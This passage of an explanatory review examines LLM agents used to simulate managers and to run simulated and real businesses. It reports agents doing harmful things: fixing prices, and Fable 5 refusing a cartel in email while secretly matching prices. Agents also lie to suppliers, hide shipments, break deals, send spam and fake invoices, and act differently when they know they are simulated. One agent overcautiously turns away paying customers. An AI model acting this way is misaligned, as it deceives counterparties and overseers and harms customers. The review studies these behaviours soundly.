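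Their result shows what could happen, but nobody has observed it in a real market. It requires a provider that trains on the prices and profits of both sellers. One of their examples of such data sharing is a change to Anthropic's consumer terms, but a firm would more likely run its pricing agent under a commercial contract. In the model, prices move towards the competitive level when sellers use different providers, receive noisier recommendations or ignore some of them. Using different providers may help less in practice, though, because their models learn from much of the same public text.

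Other theoretical work supports the general concern. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* finds that consumers do worse as competing firms' predictions become more correlated. Firms can lose as well. *The Symmetry Trap* studies games in which each player does best by acting differently from the other, and finds that identical learning agents get stuck in an outcome that wastes part of the possible gain.

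Experimenters studying delegated pricing should measure this correlation by comparing markets in which the rivals share a model with markets in which they don't. In a study of human managers, the correlation is a source of error, because rival managers have different training and experience. Two copies of one model may keep prices high partly because they respond alike, so their high prices aren't evidence that two managers would do the same.

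### Agreement with published findings

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) ran the largest test in this area of LLMs as stand-ins for people. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, they repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 in place of the participants. Depending on the model, the LLMs reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. But where the original study had found no significant effect, the LLMs produced one in 68% to 83% of cases.

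Together, these figures mean that a significant result in a simulation is very weak evidence for a new effect. If 20 of 100 new hypotheses about managers were true, a simulation with the highest rates would give a significant result for 16 of the 20 true hypotheses and 66 of the 80 false ones. Only 20% of its significant results would be correct, the same as the share of hypotheses that were true to begin with. Even if one model combined the highest rate for real effects with the lowest for null ones, the share of correct results would rise only to 23%.

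This calculation is somewhat harsh, because some of the original null results may have been real effects that a small human sample missed. Cui and colleagues also suggest that the simulated data may contain less noise. The size of a simulated effect is more informative than its significance, since it correlated at roughly 0.5 with the size of the human effect. But the simulated effects were two to three times too large.

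Too little variation between simulated people would help explain both problems. Suppose a warning about costs raises the average price by 2 among both managers and agents. If the standard deviation of prices is 10 among managers and 3 among agents, the standardised effect is 0.2 for managers and 0.67 for agents. A researcher would need about 390 managers per group to detect the effect reliably, but only about 35 agents per group. A human study planned from the simulated figures would therefore be far too small.

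A reproduction rate of 81% may also be too high. According to Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope*, a project that tested findings from 164 published social science studies with new data confirmed only about half of them, and the confirmed effects were often weaker than first reported. The two projects used different studies and methods, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a simulation that behaved like a new group of people should fail to reproduce published findings fairly often. One that nearly always reproduces them may have memorised the literature, including its mistakes.

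### Heuristic validation and statistical calibration

Hullman, Broska and colleagues, in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, use the term "heuristic validation" for the usual way of justifying simulated participants, in which a researcher shows that a model resembles people in one setting, then uses it without people in a related one. The evidence might be that the model's effects go in the right direction, that readers can't tell its answers from human ones, or that its explanations sound sensible to an expert. Such evidence can help in choosing a model, but it does not measure the model's error on the new question.

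A model can be accurate on average and still give a wrong estimate of the effect being studied. Suppose it overstates the price increases of large firms by 2 percentage points and understates those of small firms by 2. With equal numbers of each, its average error is zero, but its estimate of the difference between large and small firms is off by 4 points. Hullman and colleagues cite an example in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. When the researchers used its labels in a regression, the estimate was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

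Researchers who use statistical calibration assume the model is wrong and use human answers to measure its error. They collect answers from a sample of people, have the model answer the same cases, and use the difference to correct a larger set of simulated answers. Ludwig and colleagues, working from econometrics, likewise argue that simulated participants could be used without human answers only if they made no measurement error, and that with some human answers they "amplify, rather than fully replace" real participants.

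### Calculating the correction

The basic estimator is

corrected estimate = simulated mean + average of (human answer − model answer)

Say a researcher wants to know how much managers would raise their prices after an increase in costs. She gives 100 managers descriptions of various firms and markets, and their answers average 12 percent. The model's predictions for the same managers and cases average 18 percent, which is 6 points too high. She then has the model predict the answers for 10,000 other managers and cases drawn in the same way, and these predictions average 17 percent. The corrected estimate is 17 + (12 − 18) = 11 percent.

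The model predicts an average increase of 18 in the sampled cases and 17 in cases generally. This suggests that the sample happened to contain cases that call for larger increases, so the estimate is 1 below the managers' own average. The model can be badly wrong about the level of prices and still help, as long as its predictions are higher for the cases that lead to larger increases.

If the model is poor at that too, the full correction mostly adds noise. A weight, λ, limits the damage:

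corrected estimate = human mean − λ × (model mean on the same cases − model mean on the others)

With λ at 1, this is the basic estimator and gives 11. With λ at 0, it leaves out the model's predictions and gives 12. The best weight depends on the correlation r between the managers' answers and the model's predictions of them. With the best weight and unlimited simulated answers, n managers give as precise an estimate as n / (1 − r²) managers would without the model. The table applies this to 100 managers and assumes that the human and simulated answers have the same variance.

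| Correlation r | Best weight | 100 managers are worth, with the best weight | 100 managers are worth, with the full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 104 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 526 | 500 |

With 10,000 simulated answers instead of an unlimited number, the 526 falls to about 505 and the other gains hardly change. When the correlation is only 0.2, the full correction gives a less precise estimate than the managers' answers alone, so a researcher should check the correlation before using the basic estimator.

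Actual gains have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 simulated ones were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. For a simple average, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between human and simulated decisions. Another project, which used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys, gained up to 14%. At that rate, a researcher with 100 managers could get the same precision by recruiting 14 more instead of using the model.

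The gain from calibration depends on predicting individual answers. The much higher correlation of 0.85 in the study of 70 survey experiments was for the average effects of whole experiments, so it does not mean the gains would be larger. Individual answers are harder to predict, partly because people often answer the same question differently on different days.

Calibration also has to cover every condition that the researcher wants to compare. If all 100 managers decided in a stable market, the researcher can use their answers to measure the model's error only in a stable market. The error could be much larger after a new competitor enters, so a study of the competitor's effect needs managers in both situations.

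Finally, a researcher should use one group of managers to choose the prompt and another to calculate the correction. If she tries 30 prompts, keeps the one that best matches her sample, and then measures the model's error on the same sample, she will underestimate that error.

### When the target is executives

The human sample must come from the population that the claim is about. If the claim is about chief executives, a correction based on a hundred business students would move the model's answers towards those of students, and the result would look just as precise as one based on executives. A researcher who knows how the sample differs from the population can give executives' answers more weight if the sample includes too few of them, but weighting can't help if it includes none.

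Managers can be clustered, just as runs can. Suppose the 100 managers work at only five firms, 20 at each, and firms account for 30% of the variation in their answers. By the earlier formula, the 100 managers provide about as much information as 15 independent managers. Recruiting one manager from each of 30 firms would give a more precise estimate, but would require persuading 30 firms to take part.

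Samples of executives may be very small. If the difference between human and simulated answers has a standard deviation of 8 points, a sample of 100 executives gives the model's average error to within about 1.6 points with 95% confidence, while a sample of 12 gives it only to within about 5. Adding more simulated answers cannot reduce that uncertainty, and neither can making them more elaborate, for example by building virtual executives from public records. The few executives who agree to take part may also differ from those who decline.

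Researchers can partly get round this by using human answers to similar questions. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use such answers to decide how many simulated answers to trust. Suppose 40% of people would agree with a statement, but 60% of simulated people do. With only a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include 40%. In their illustration, it excludes 40% from about 18 answers onwards, and adding more only makes the researcher more confident in the wrong figure.

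The method therefore simulates answers to older questions that people have already answered, and finds the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still usually contain the human average. It then uses that number for the new question. Huang and colleagues tested eight models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o came closest to Americans' answers to 385 opinion questions, but the intervals for pupils' answers to mathematics questions were wide for all eight models. Using the method for executives would require a set of business questions that executives had already answered, and the new question would have to resemble them. The method might fail for a question about a technology or crisis that none of the older questions covered.

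Simulated participants can also help researchers find faulty questions before putting them to the few executives they have. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives a draft study to 50 simulated people and checks their reasoning for signs that they understood a question in different ways. For instance, one executive might take "your prices" to mean list prices, while another might take it to mean prices after discounts. The simulated people don't need to answer as real people would, because an ambiguous question is faulty no matter who notices the ambiguity. Twelve researchers who tried the tool on their own studies found it useful, and its criticisms often matched problems that they had otherwise found only through pilot studies or interviews with people.

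## Comparing the simulated business with a real one

To find out whether an LLM agent will run a real business as it ran a simulated one, someone has to put it in charge of a real one. A sample of human answers can correct a prediction about managers, but it can't be used to predict how an agent will run a firm's shop. Andon Labs has tested agents in both simulated and real businesses, so much of the evidence comes from its work.

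### A simulated vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves goods from storage into the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs says a full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent has to keep its plans and records consistent for much longer than in a 300-round pricing game.

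The table gives a selection of results from September and November 2026.

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
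| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

Newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 finished behind Opus 5, and Fable 5.2, which recognised the test, came twelfth on the full list. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, nearly four times the best score in the table. That estimate is not a record of people playing.

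The scores also leave out the cost of running the agent. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

### Agents that can write to their rivals

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own machine and score. The agents can email one another, trade goods and make agreements. Researchers can read the emails for offers to collude, whereas in the pricing experiments described earlier they had to infer collusion from prices because the agents could not communicate.

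Reports in 2026 found that price-fixing varied by model. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back. A NeuronFeed news summary, *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, reported that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten. But Fable 5 was also the only model to start price-fixing in an Arena test against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

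In its reasoning, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but it then fixed prices and called it market stabilisation. In one case it refused a cartel invitation by email while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so an investigator who had only the emails would have found a clear refusal.

In July, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, while it and Sol both undercut Kimi K3. Opus 5 also became a wholesaler and offered competitors bulk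 discounts if they followed its retail prices.

In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games without colluding. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, according to Andon Labs. Four games is a small sample, since a model that colluded in half of its games would still play four without colluding about one time in 16. The opponents were also different, as none of the models that had fixed prices in June and July took part. The thirty rejections are better evidence than the four games because they show that Opus 5.5 considered colluding and decided against it.

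Even so, all three models gave suppliers false information, so a firm could not conclude that they were honest. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so memory errors don't explain these cases.

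Different simulations can also give different impressions of the same model. TechFeed points out that Anthropic's release documents for Opus 5 reported the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, and that Andon Labs published the July results five days later. Both findings can be correct, because Anthropic tested the model in standard audits, while Andon Labs had it compete for money against rivals it could write to. If behavior doesn't carry over from one artificial setting to another, there is little reason to assume it will carry over to a real shop.

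### A real shop in an office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small fridge and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, one reason for the experiment was to see how the simulated results carried over to the physical world. For about a month, the agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, acted as the wholesaler.

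The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned the discount, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

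Many of these losses began with a customer's request. The public description of Vending-Bench 2 includes customers who demand refunds, but no one like the real customer whose joking request for a tungsten cube led others to ask for them. Andon Labs based the difficulties it added in the second version of the simulation on what it had seen in real machines, so the simulation resembles a real shop partly by design, and the resemblance isn't independent evidence that it predicts well. The simulation's prompt also names the company "Vendings and Stuff", the name the real agent chose for its shop, which gives a model that has read about the shop another clue that it is in a simulation.

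Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the following months, when the business improved. Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, gave the agent a customer database and a record of each item's cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weekly losses became rare, and the agent opened shops in New York and London.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite this executive, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

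The experiment can't show which change helped most, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed. The customers changed too, as Anthropic's staff got tired of pressing the agent for bargains, and that may have mattered a great deal. Late in 2025, Anthropic lent the agent to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. It started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Tangermann's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money*. The journalists talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). So an agent that was getting by in one office went broke in another in the same season, a difference that a single score for "running a shop" would not show.

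By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying of the office vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him but gives no figures for a human shopkeeper. His remark seems to conflict with his company's estimate that a good human strategy would earn several times what the best models earn in simulation. Either skill affects earnings much more in the simulated year than at the real machine, or one of the two judgements is wrong.

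Petersson also said that agents do better when the business is simpler. Before a conference, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* sent purchasing requests to one of his agents. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the event. By then, Andon Labs also had agents running a café in Stockholm and a shop with two human employees. A Gemini model lost $6,000 at the café before a GPT model replaced it, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

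### Fifteen businesses with real customers

On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs began a harder test, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), in which three models invented businesses and sold to the public. Each model started five companies with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Each company's resources included a bank account, a debit card, a payment system, web hosting and email (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours and easy refunds. The product also had to be something customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

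All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra came first despite selling nothing. It spent only about $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf, and asked for human help 21 times. It also turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

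Astra was right by the test's own scoring, because a business that never opened would have lost nothing and beaten all 15. This scoring has a construct validity problem, as does CEO-Bench's use of final cash as its score. An investor who wanted to know which model could build a company would learn more from the sales column.

The order of the top two is also uncertain. One of Fable's companies, which printed funeral programmes, lost $503, about half of Fable's total loss. Without it, Fable's average loss would have been about $128. But that company also brought in $338, almost half of Fable's revenue, and 77 hours is too short to tell whether it was a bad business or needed more time to become profitable.

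All 12 sales came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase. Faisal compares this with about 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, Fable would have made about 26 sales instead of 11, and at the same average price the extra revenue would have covered most of its losses. But few websites run by people convert 4% of visitors in their first three days, so part of the gap is probably due to the age of the shops. None of the figures include the cost of running the models.

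Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, had already run a test of similar length with looser rules. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. After Qwen 3.8 reached its limit on outgoing email, it sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 collected addresses from a job seekers' forum and sent them so many messages that one recipient complained publicly. The researchers stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

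No such campaign appears in the accounts of MMM-Bench. The reason may be the ban on unsolicited messages or the newer models, but we can't tell because the two tests had no models in common.

### What a matched comparison would need

The best agents make thousands of dollars in Vending-Bench 2 and lose money with real customers. But the two tests differ in almost everything, so these results don't prove that simulations make the models look more capable than they are.

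| | Vending-Bench 2 | MMM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One simulated year | 77 hours |
| Task | Run a vending machine in a fixed location | Invent an online business and find its first customers |
| Starting money | $500 | $1,000 |
| Rules | Pay the daily fee | No unsolicited messages, easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours |
| Customers | Simulated, with demand that depends on price, season and weather | Strangers who clicked on an advertisement |

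The difference in running time alone could explain much of the gap. GPT-6 Astra's profit in the simulation averaged about $41 a day, or $132 over 77 hours, and a new business usually earns less than its average at the start. If CEO-Bench had ended after a month, Fable 5's best later run would have been recorded as a failure, because the company was still spending its starting cash.

The two tests also differ in the models they cover. Fable 5.2 took part in both, but the other published simulation scores are for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, whereas MMM-Bench tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. This mismatch also makes the models' conduct hard to compare. In MMM-Bench, Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable 5.2 refused to do so and called it "a false statement about identity". In the simulation, the earlier Fable 5 had invented competing quotes. Fable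 5.2 may have behaved differently because it is a newer version, because the type of falsehood was different, or because a real company would receive the form.

For a matched test, researchers would copy a working shop's stock, prices, suppliers, bank balance and messages into a simulation, then let the same model continue from that point in both places with the same prompt and tools. Andon Labs has begun to build such copies, which ZenML describes as "digital clones" of real businesses. The first decisions after the split would be the most informative, because the shop and its copy would still be in the same state. Once the agent has ordered different goods in each, differences in profit may come from those goods.

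The test would also need several shops and considerably more than three models, because a simulation that ranked three models at random would match their real order one time in six. The researchers should write down beforehand which measures they expect the simulation to get right, such as the average mark-up, the share of discount requests the agent grants, or the number of false statements it makes to suppliers.

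Price-fixing would be the hardest behaviour to match in a real business. A shop run from an office fridge has no rival to collude with, and letting agents run a real cartel as a test would be irresponsible. Researchers could instead let several real shops message one another, record every proposal, and block each one before it affected a price. Something close to this happened by accident in Project Vend, where the agents were ready to sign a contract setting a January price for onions until a member of staff told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

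Even if the simulation copied the real business perfectly, an agent that could tell which one it was in might behave differently. According to slides from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), models do behave differently in simulation. The slides describe a case in which Fable 5 cited the fact that its customers were simulated as a reason to skip a payment. A matched comparison would therefore combine the effect of this knowledge with the effects of everything the simulation leaves out. To separate them, the researchers could vary what they tell the agent, as in the pricing test suggested earlier.

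### Agents that trade for other people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) connected a simulated market to real people in a different way. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude interview them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. An agent then bargained for each employee, who could not step in. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

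Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods, and only one run counted. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. This random assignment gives the comparison between models good internal validity.

People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did. The employees hardly noticed the difference, rating the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred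 their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. A firm may therefore be unable to tell from its staff's satisfaction that it has bought a weak agent.

Anthropic also reports that telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. This evidence is weaker, because the employees chose their own instructions. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, and the gap nearly vanished when Anthropic controlled for those prices. Aggressive instructions had an estimated effect of 5.2 percentage points on the chance of a sale, close to the 6.6 points for having Opus, and neither effect was statistically significant. With 69 people and two mixed runs, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of wording. Anthropic notes that its finding is in tension with other research,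 in which how people prompted their agents did affect the results.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and had an agent trade on their behalf. They also ranked ten books themselves, which let Anthropic check how well the agents knew their preferences. The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their owners did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly.

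Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. The experimenters set the instructions this time, which removes the main weakness of the earlier comparison. The result is compatible with the pricing experiments, where rewording the instructions changed prices substantially, because agents that swap a book once have no history of rival prices to respond to and face no risk of a price war.

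For firms, the design of Project Swap may be more useful than its numerical results. The people and their preferences were real, one run had real consequences, and the re-runs showed what would have happened with a different agent. A company could test purchasing agents the same way, by letting one negotiate a set of actual contracts and then replaying the negotiations with other models. Anthropic could rerun both sides of every real trade because both were agents. A human supplier who has already signed can't negotiate again as if for the first time, so the company would have to simulate the supplier, and the replays would only be as good as that simulation.

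### Firms that already use pricing software

Real markets also provide evidence on what happens when firms let software set their prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations whose pricing suddenly changed in ways that suggested the use of software, such as faster responses to rivals.

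Profit margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. In local markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This pattern is consistent with the software weakening competition. Better demand forecasts would not easily explain it, because they should also help a station that has no rivals or adopts alone.

A station that buys software may differ from others in ways that also affect its margin, such as having a new manager. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station, since a decision at headquarters depends less on conditions at any one site. The method still assumes that headquarters did not simultaneously make another change that raised margins.

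Unlike the simulations, these data come from a market with real customers, real costs and a competition authority that could investigate. But they cannot isolate the effect of LLMs, because the software went on sale years before firms could buy LLM agents. The researchers also could not see how the software chose a price. An LLM agent might keep prices higher because it was trained on text about price wars, or lower because its prompt includes an instruction to win customers.

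To study LLMs in the same way, researchers would need to know when each firm switched from older software to an LLM agent, and which model and instructions it used. They could then compare its margins with those of similar firms that kept the older software. They could not identify the switch from sudden pricing changes alone, because both kinds of software can respond to a rival within minutes. The dates would have to come from the firms, their software suppliers or a regulator that can demand them.

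## What organisational research can take from a simulation

A simulation may suggest ideas worth testing on people or firms even if it cannot forecast how a real business will fare. Tranchero and colleagues make the strongest case for using LLM agents this way in management research. Experiments with people or companies are slow and expensive, so researchers usually run them only when they already have a definite prediction. LLM agents could let researchers explore a theory cheaply first, without writing rules by hand as older simulations required.

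In the framework called Generative AI-Based Experimentation (GABE), the researcher starts with a theory and turns it into a game. Ordinary software runs the game. It gives each agent a goal and information, asks for a choice, and records the choice and the agent's reason for it. The researcher first repeats an experiment already run with people, then changes one feature at a time to find out when the original result disappears. The researcher then tests promising findings in a study of people.

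### Searching under the streetlight

Their example is the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data already exist. It is named after a story about a drunk man who looks for his keys under a lamp post because the light is there. Hoelzemann, Manso, Nagaraj and Tranchero had tested the effect on 350 people over 1,400 rounds. Two of them also worked on GABE, so the simulation could use the original materials.

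Five players choose among five mountains. One mountain contains a diamond, one a ruby and three a topaz. The players know what each gem is worth but not where it is. They choose one after another, seeing the earlier choices, and then learn what lies under every mountain that someone chose. They then choose again, and each player earns the combined value of their two gems. Players who choose the same mountain each receive the gem's full value. In some rounds, the experimenters reveal the location of one gem at the start.

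To see why this information can do harm, suppose a diamond is worth 10, a ruby 6 and a topaz 1. If the players know nothing, they have no safe choice and spread out over the five mountains. Together they collect 19 in the first period, and in the second they all take the diamond and collect 50, for a total of 69 out of a possible 100. If they know where the ruby is, a player can earn 12 by taking it twice, but can expect only 10.25 from exploring alone (3.25 in the first period and 7 in the second). Everyone therefore takes the ruby, the group earns 60, and nobody finds the diamond.

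Tranchero and colleagues ran 500 rounds with GPT-4 agents. The table gives the group's earnings as a percentage of the maximum, and the percentage of rounds in which somebody found the diamond.

| Gem revealed at the start | Earnings, people | Earnings, agents | Diamond found, people | Diamond found, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 69 | 99 | 100 |
| Topaz | 72 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Ruby | 58 | 61 | 46 | 3 |
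| Diamond | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The agents' earnings were very close to people's. Revealing the ruby lowered earnings by 10 percentage points among people and 8 among agents. But it lowered the chance of finding the diamond by 53 points among people and 97 among agents. The agents got the direction of that effect right but overstated its size by 44 points, which is only slightly better than the 53-point error from predicting no effect.

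In theory, nobody should find the diamond once the ruby is visible, so the agents followed the theory more closely than people did. Some human players said they had explored out of boredom, and others chose at random. The agents almost never behaved this way, which seriously limits their use for studying innovation, because breakthroughs often come from people who ignore the safe option.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain the agreement. When Tranchero and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the original study, its answers were nonsense. When they asked it to predict the results, it gave earnings of 75% of the maximum both with the ruby revealed and with nothing revealed. A model that had memorised the finding would have predicted lower earnings with the ruby revealed. The comparison is also good evidence for the method, since the agents' play produced a pattern that was absent from GPT-4's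 direct predictions.

### The extensions that nobody has tested on people

The remaining 3,300 rounds have no human counterpart. All 3,800 rounds cost about $2,125. Tranchero and colleagues estimate that paying people to play them would have cost $375,000, excluding the version in which the gems were worth millions.

Their most striking extension made players who chose the same gem share its value. The streetlight effect vanished, and the agents found the diamond in every round, whichever gem they saw at the start. An economist could have worked out this boundary condition, a limit on when the theory applies, with simple arithmetic and no agents, though Tranchero and colleagues say it was hard to foresee. With the values above, a second player who joins the first at the ruby gets at most 3, while an unexplored mountain is worth 3.25 on average. If the five players take different mountains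 in both periods, they collect 38 out of 100 no matter what they know at the start. The simulated groups earned between 34% and 38%. The simulation shows that GPT-4 responds to the incentive, but whether people respond as strongly is still open.

Tranchero and colleagues also increased the group from five agents to as many as 30. The agents still crowded around the ruby, and some justified this by pointing out how many others had chosen it. They suggest social conformity as a new mechanism behind the streetlight effect. However, groups of five agents had already almost stopped finding the diamond, so there was very little left for conformity to explain. A better test would be to hide the earlier choices from some agents and see whether they explored more.

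People might behave very differently in a large group. If 30 people acted as six groups of five, each with the original 46% chance of finding the diamond, at least one group would find it in about 98% of rounds. Conformity could lower that figure, but the simulation leaves out the restless minority who would make a large group different. Tranchero and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote.

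In another set of runs, between one and five of the agents were given a taste for risk, a concern for the group or a wish to explore. Exploration rose with the number of such agents. This was partly built in, because the exploring agents' instructions made finding the diamond their only goal. Less obviously, the agents without special instructions also explored more when their companions were risk-lovers. If people do the same, a research organisation might need only a few adventurous members to change how everyone searches. An experimenter could test this by paying some human players a bonus for finding the diamond.

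Two other changes made little difference. The agents still chose the ruby when they did not know how many gems of each kind there were and when every gem was worth a million times more. The second result is weak evidence about high stakes because the agents received no money.

### How far a match carries

Because simulated results can't falsify a theory, Tranchero and colleagues want experiments with people or observational data to confirm them. They call the method abductive, which means reasoning from a surprising pattern to its most likely explanation. The later version in the *Strategic Management Journal*, *Simulating strategic interactions with AI agents*, presents the method as a way to prototype human experiments and generate hypotheses. But its summary for managers goes further and says that firms can use such simulations to stress-test their assumptions. A firm that does this without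 also running a test with people is using the agents as proxies for people.

The journal version also discusses agents as "model organisms" for strategy, a term from biology. Biologists study fruit flies partly because flies and humans share many genes through common descent. Philosophers still ask how such organisms represent other systems and what justifies choosing them (*Model Organisms*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2026). An LLM is trained on human writing but doesn't share our biology or working lives, so researchers have to justify using it by comparing it with people.

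In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman and colleagues object to heuristic validation because a match in one setting does not measure the error in another, even when the settings are similar. They cite Tranchero and colleagues as an example of "near generalization", in which researchers validate agents in one version of a game and then rely on them when a detail changes, such as the number of players. Hullman and colleagues also doubt that simulations can reliably find boundary conditions, because the model's bias can move the boundary.

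The doubt is well founded, since an effect shrinks towards zero as it approaches its boundary. Hullman and colleagues describe another project in which simulations predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that small changes in wording that greatly changed the meaning led to notable differences between the answers of people and models, even for a model trained on psychological data. Telling players that they must share a gem is also a small change in wording that greatly changes the meaning.

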